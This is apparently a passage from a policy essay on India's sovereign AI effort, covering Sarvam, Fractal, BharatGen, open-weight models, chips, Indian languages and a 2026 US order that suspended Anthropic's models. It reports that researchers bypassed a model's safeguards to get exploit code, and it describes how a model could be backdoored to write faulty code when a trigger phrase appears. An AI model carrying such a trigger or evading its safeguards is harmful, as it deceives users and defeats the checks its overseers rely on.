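Sarvam AI is a better test of whether India has people who can train large models. It used the mission's computers to train models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and Vaishnaw mentioned both to Parliament in July 2026. The larger one is 50% larger than the largest model Fractal proposed. In November another mission company, Chariot Artificial Intelligence, launched a language model and a speech model it had pre-trained from scratch in India, according to Prokerala's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). So Indian teams can do this work, even if Vembu is right that the country has little tradition of it.

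Doing it as well as the leaders is harder. Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) also called Indian AI the weakest in the rest of its headline. It counted 257 models on sale worldwide in August, two of them Indian, and found that American and Chinese models handled almost all of India's AI work. A low price helps Indian customers and fits Raghavan's aim of AI that answers cheaply. But it does not prove that the models were cheap to make, because the government subsidised the computing.

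The award to BharatGen, the IIT Bombay consortium, is a better guide to what India expects an ambitious model to cost. At ₹988.6 crore, about $112 million, it is 29 times Fractal's and about half of the ₹1,971 crore that IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products* gives as the budget for all the mission's foundation models. BharatGen is supposed to work up to a trillion parameters, and the model it had released by 2026 had 17 billion. The award is more than 200,000 times what Fathom-R1-14B cost, but less than 0.3% of the $40 billion that Velamakanni was prepared to lose.

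### Fractal's commercial interest

Fractal applied for public money under a policy that its chief executive promotes, which is a reason to examine his arguments carefully. But the award is too small to explain his views, since Fractal (2026) reported revenue of ₹3,300 crore in the year to March 2026, about a hundred times as much. The reputation from building a national model may be worth more, and Velamakanni told investors that research helps to "signal to clients" what Fractal can do.

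Fractal could also have paid for the large reasoning model itself. It spent ₹212 crore on research and development that year, nearly twice the project's budget, and finished the year with ₹2,052 crore in cash. But in July Fractal (2026) told investors that its research spending went mainly to three commercial businesses. The first is Cogentiq, its platform for running AI agents inside large companies. Velamakanni said he wanted his researchers to "work backwards from revenue".

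Cogentiq runs on whichever model the client prefers, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and the client pays the model's developer directly. Velamakanni said in March that Fractal was "not competing at the model layer" and should be excited when one of these companies releases a better model. In May he described the past two years as a race about AI infrastructure, which he said the frontier labs and infrastructure providers had "decisively won".

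In his November 2026 letter to shareholders, Velamakanni says he expects falling prices to do for AI what they did for mobile data in India, and companies to automate decisions that now cost too much to automate. As Ruchica S reports, he compares today's companies to factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old layout, and so gained little. Fractal hopes to earn its money by reorganizing how companies work so that they benefit more from AI. It expects larger contracts, partnerships and acquisitions to speed up its growth, according to Business Standard's *Fractal Analytics bets on large AI deals, partnerships to drive growth* (2026).

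Velamakanni can run a company on foreign models and ask the state to fund Indian ones without contradicting himself, because national security is worth something to India but earns Fractal no revenue. Fractal's spending also supports his complaint that Indian companies won't take the risk alone.

The letter does weaken his case in another way. If AI keeps getting cheaper and Fractal can prosper by applying whichever model is best, then Nilekani's prediction about commodities is coming true, at least for business customers. And if the infrastructure race is over, it is harder to believe that a modest Indian fund could produce one of the world's best models. Velamakanni can still reply that prices don't matter if a foreign government can cut India off. He told investors in July that clients wanted control over their results whether or not they lost access to a model, and he offered Cogentiq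 as an answer because it works with several models. That protects a client if one supplier cuts it off, but wouldn't help if all the good ones did so at once.

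## Whether India can rely on foreign models

Velamakanni's case for Indian models rests on autonomy, so it matters how easily another government can cut off India's access to foreign models. Both sides argued about this for years without an actual example, until one occurred in June 2026.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for cyberdefence. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Its other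 models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order.

The letter cited national security but didn't specify the concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic has an interest in playing the report down, but if it is right, the order stopped Indians from using an American model for something they could have done with a Chinese one.

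On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic had withdrawn the models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned for some US organisations, while Anthropic was still discussing access for foreign organisations with the government.

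In the meantime, Anthropic had also added a filter to Fable 5 that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it stops a larger number of harmless coding requests and passes them to an older model. Customers of a hosted model have to accept such changes.

### The response in India

*Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports that India is Anthropic's second-largest market. The day before the order, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the country's largest IT services company, announced that it would train 50,000 employees on Claude. But analysts told Business Today (2026) that they expected little immediate disruption, because most such projects were at an early stage and the large IT companies worked with several suppliers. One analyst worried that multinational clients would be more cautious about investing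 if they could no longer run the same model in all their locations.

Sridhar Vembu, another of Zoho's founders, wrote that "globalization is dead and Bharat must find her own way ahead", using the Hindi name for India. More modestly, he advised Indian organisations to try smaller models, including domestic and open-source ones, Outlook Business reported. Others wanted a fund of ₹500 billion a year, according to Stan. That is nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget. People on social media criticised Nilekani's old advice against building "one more LLM".

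Velamakanni is not known to have commented publicly on the order itself, although it was the best evidence yet for his position. The closest he came was saying a few weeks later that sovereignty is not self-sufficiency.

The government responded within days by asking NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy and by planning more data centres in India, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. On 25 June S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in the IT ministry, raised the matter with American officials at a Washington summit on technology supply chains. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he told reporters, according to the ANI report *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). He said the Americans had explained how they would ensure that access would not be a problem "for trusted partners". According to Deccan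 Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*, the US assured India that it would not cut off access once provided.

This assurance is worth something, since breaking it would embarrass Washington, but it has large gaps. Both versions come from Krishnan, and neither explains who counts as a trusted partner. When the Commerce Department used the same phrase a day later, the organisations that got Mythos 5 back were American. The June order also made no exception for friendly countries. A promise not to withdraw access would not have helped India with Mythos 5, because India never had access to it.

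Mythos 5 matters because, according to Anthropic, it finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model. A government with such a model can repair its own systems before somebody attacks them. Gupta (2026) reports in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* that by early July the IT ministry had stopped waiting and was testing critical code with other frontier models while speeding up work on Indian ones. The testing worked at once because other suppliers existed, but the work on Indian models will take years.

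### What follows from the order

The order shows that a foreign government can withdraw a hosted model within hours, even if India has done nothing to provoke it. Velamakanni had warned of a contest between states, but this order came after one American company reported a flaw in another's product. Good relations with Washington do not protect India against this kind of accident.

India's loss was fairly small, though. A company that relied on Fable 5 could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's, so it lost only the difference between the best model and the next best for 18 days. A domestic training programme would not have prevented this, because no Indian model was close to Fable 5. India would need its own frontier model to replace the best American one, but a good model that nobody can switch off would be enough to keep a hospital or tax office running.

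Using several suppliers is the cheapest precaution, but it works less well if they are all American. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI around the same time to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A company signed up with both Anthropic and OpenAI would have had trouble getting the newest model from either.

Open-weight models are a better safeguard, because the user holds a copy of the parameters. Many Indian developers already relied on them in April 2025. That month, the Carnegie Endowment reported a strong view among participants in a discussion of US–Indian technology policy that export controls should not apply to such models. BasisPoint Insight's *What Silicon Valley’s Open-Weight AI Push Means for India* describes how a bank could use them. Indian rules require payment data to stay in the country,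 so the bank would run an American open-weight model in its own data centre for any task involving an account. An Indian model such as Sarvam's would answer routine questions in Hindi or Tamil, and the bank would use an expensive hosted model only for the few tasks that need it. Sarvam charges about ₹4 per million input tokens and ₹16 per million output tokens, so a 500-token question with a 300-token answer costs less than a hundredth of a rupee.

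One good reply from advocates of training models in India is that a downloaded model becomes outdated. Its developer may keep the next version private, or the developer's government may forbid its release, leaving the user with a model that falls further behind every year. Post-training helps for a while, as Fractal showed when it improved a Chinese base model, but it can't keep an old model level with new ones indefinitely.

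A foreign model may also have faults that its users can't see, because nobody can read its parameters the way a programmer reads code. A developer could train a model to write sound software except when a certain phrase appears in the prompt, and testers who didn't know the phrase would probably miss the fault. Bias is easier to find. A Chinese model may take Beijing's side on the disputed Himalayan border, for example, but an Indian developer can test for this and train against it. Training a model in India makes deliberate sabotage by another state less likely, but it doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. An Indian model trained on the output of a foreign one can also inherit its biases.

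The last reply is that people learn to train large models by doing it, so if India waited until foreign developers stopped publishing theirs, it would have to start with beginners. This is the best of the three arguments because it holds even while open models are plentiful and good. It is also fairly cheap to act on, since Sarvam's team gained this experience at a tiny fraction of the $40 billion Velamakanni was willing to risk. The argument justifies a steady programme of training medium-sized models, but not an attempt to build the best in the world.

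### Sarvam and the Chinese models

In June Sarvam's chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, responded to the American order by warning Indians not to confuse access with ownership. He told Business Today (2026) that Sarvam had trained its models on about 3,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips and was working towards a model with a trillion parameters. He also announced a platform on which banks and governments could run models.

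The platform, Token Factory, opened in November with Sarvam's own model and Chinese ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, all running on computers in India. This caused an online backlash, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026). The timing was awkward because Sarvam's other co-founder, Raghavan, had given his "digital colony" warning that same week.

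The critics have a point about consistency, but running DeepSeek's model on Sarvam's computers is safer than it sounds. When the Indian government restricted DeepSeek's own service, its main worry was that Indian data would be stored on Chinese servers, according to the Carnegie Endowment. On Sarvam's computers, the data stays in India and DeepSeek cannot cut off the service. The remaining risks are that the model has hidden faults and that future versions may not be available.

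Companies also have a practical reason to want such a service. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's R1 takes up 671 gigabytes. A standard machine with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so running the model this way takes two machines. Most firms would rather rent a share of somebody else's machines than buy their own.

Sarvam was also following its customers, since Indian companies were already turning to Chinese open-weight models to save money, as Nikkei Asia reported in KrASIA's *Indian companies look to Chinese LLMs as AI costs bite*. Puneet Kumar, who runs the Indian venture capital arm of Mirae Asset, said these models cut costs by an "order of magnitude" for several startups he had met. Evidently Sarvam expects some customers to prefer the Chinese models to its own, even though its training was subsidised.

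Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?*, agree that a company with public support must answer for the capabilities it was supposed to develop. But they mostly blame the government for picking a few champions without creating an industry around them. On this view, hosting other people's models is a normal business that an AI industry needs.

Sarvam's example supports Nilekani's 2024 advice more than Raghavan's warning. The company, India's best-known model builder, has invested in infrastructure that can run whichever model customers want. Sarvam could use the income to train its next model, or it could conclude from that income that training isn't worth the trouble. The trillion-parameter model will be a good test of which happens.

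### Imported chips

An Indian model still runs on foreign hardware. Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) points out that India also depends on foreign software frameworks and that the United States has been extending its controls from chips to models. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped the number of advanced chips India could import, but the Trump administration dropped it that May.

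Some people argue that India should remove whatever dependence it can, and that models are much easier to make than advanced chips. Others argue that training Indian models is pointless as long as Washington can cut off the supply of chips. The first argument seems more convincing, because losing access to foreign models and losing access to chips would take effect at different speeds.

| What India uses | What another country can cut off | What keeps working |
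|---|---|---|
| A foreign model on the developer's servers | The model, within hours | Only models that the order spares |
| A foreign open-weight model on Indian servers | Later versions and new chips | The downloaded version |
| An Indian model on imported chips | New chips and technical support | The model and the chips already installed |

A ban on chip exports would leave India with the roughly 38,000 GPUs in its national programme, which would keep working for years. The ban would do the most harm to Velamakanni's most ambitious goal, keeping up with the frontier, because that requires a constant supply of new chips. India could keep public services running for quite a while without them. Chip dependence is therefore a stronger objection to an Indian frontier programme than to medium-sized Indian models. It also counts against relying on open-weight models, which need the same chips.

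Pranay Kotasthane, a policy researcher at the Takshashila Institution, suggests that India work instead on the software layer between models and chips. In Subtext by Zerodha's *Pranay Kotasthane on navigating an uncertain world*, he argues that this could give India leverage and would use its experience in programming and chip design. Most AI programs reach Nvidia's chips through its CUDA software, and moving to another company's chips can mean rewriting a lot of code. Building this layer would make it easier to buy chips from more than one supplier, though it wouldn't give India a chip factory.

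### How well foreign models handle Indian languages

Even reliable foreign models could serve most Indians badly. Models learn a language from examples, and far more text exists in English than in Marathi, let alone Santali. Many models also split text in Indian scripts into more tokens than the same text in English, which makes it slower and more expensive to process.

Anthropic acknowledged a gap between English and Indian languages when it described its plans for its Bengaluru office. It had collected better training data in ten of the most widely spoken Indian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Malayalam and Urdu, and reported improvements. So a foreign company can narrow the gap if it sees a market. But the ten leave out 12 of India's 22 scheduled languages, including Odia, which has more than 35 million speakers.

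OpenAI's benchmark IndQA, published in November 2025, gives some idea of the gaps in foreign models' knowledge of India. Indian experts wrote its 2,278 questions about the country's culture and everyday life in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, scored about 35%. But OpenAI had kept only questions that most of its own models got wrong, so the score is a poor guide to how the model performs in ordinary use. GPT-5 is also several generations old now. And IndQA mainly tests knowledge of India, so a model can write flawless Tamil and still do badly on it.

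ThePrint reported that Sarvam's models work by voice and in 22 Indian languages, which the company considers an advantage in a country where most people can't read, write or type in English. BasisPoint Insight says American models still make mistakes in languages Sarvam handles. But the number of languages a model supports doesn't show how well it works in each, and Sarvam's models are probably worse in Bodo than in Hindi.

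Speech makes the task harder. When a farmer phones a typical voice service, one program turns her words into text, a language model writes an answer, and another program reads it out. If the first program mishears the name of a pesticide, even the best language model may give dangerous advice. Such errors are more likely with dialects, many of which official lists omit. The census counts Bhojpuri, with about 50 million speakers, as a form of Hindi, so a service can cover all 22 scheduled languages without being tested on Bhojpuri.

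Anthropic is working with Karya, an Indian company that collects language data, and with Indian non-profits on evaluations for tasks in farming and law. These should be more useful to a ministry than a general benchmark for judging whether a model is good enough for its farmers or courts.

The language argument is strongest for speech and for smaller languages, where foreign companies have the least to gain. Public money for recordings and text in these areas would help whichever model India uses. It might also pay for small Indian speech models, which cost far less than a frontier LLM. The argument is weaker for Hindi and the other big languages, since foreign companies want those customers.
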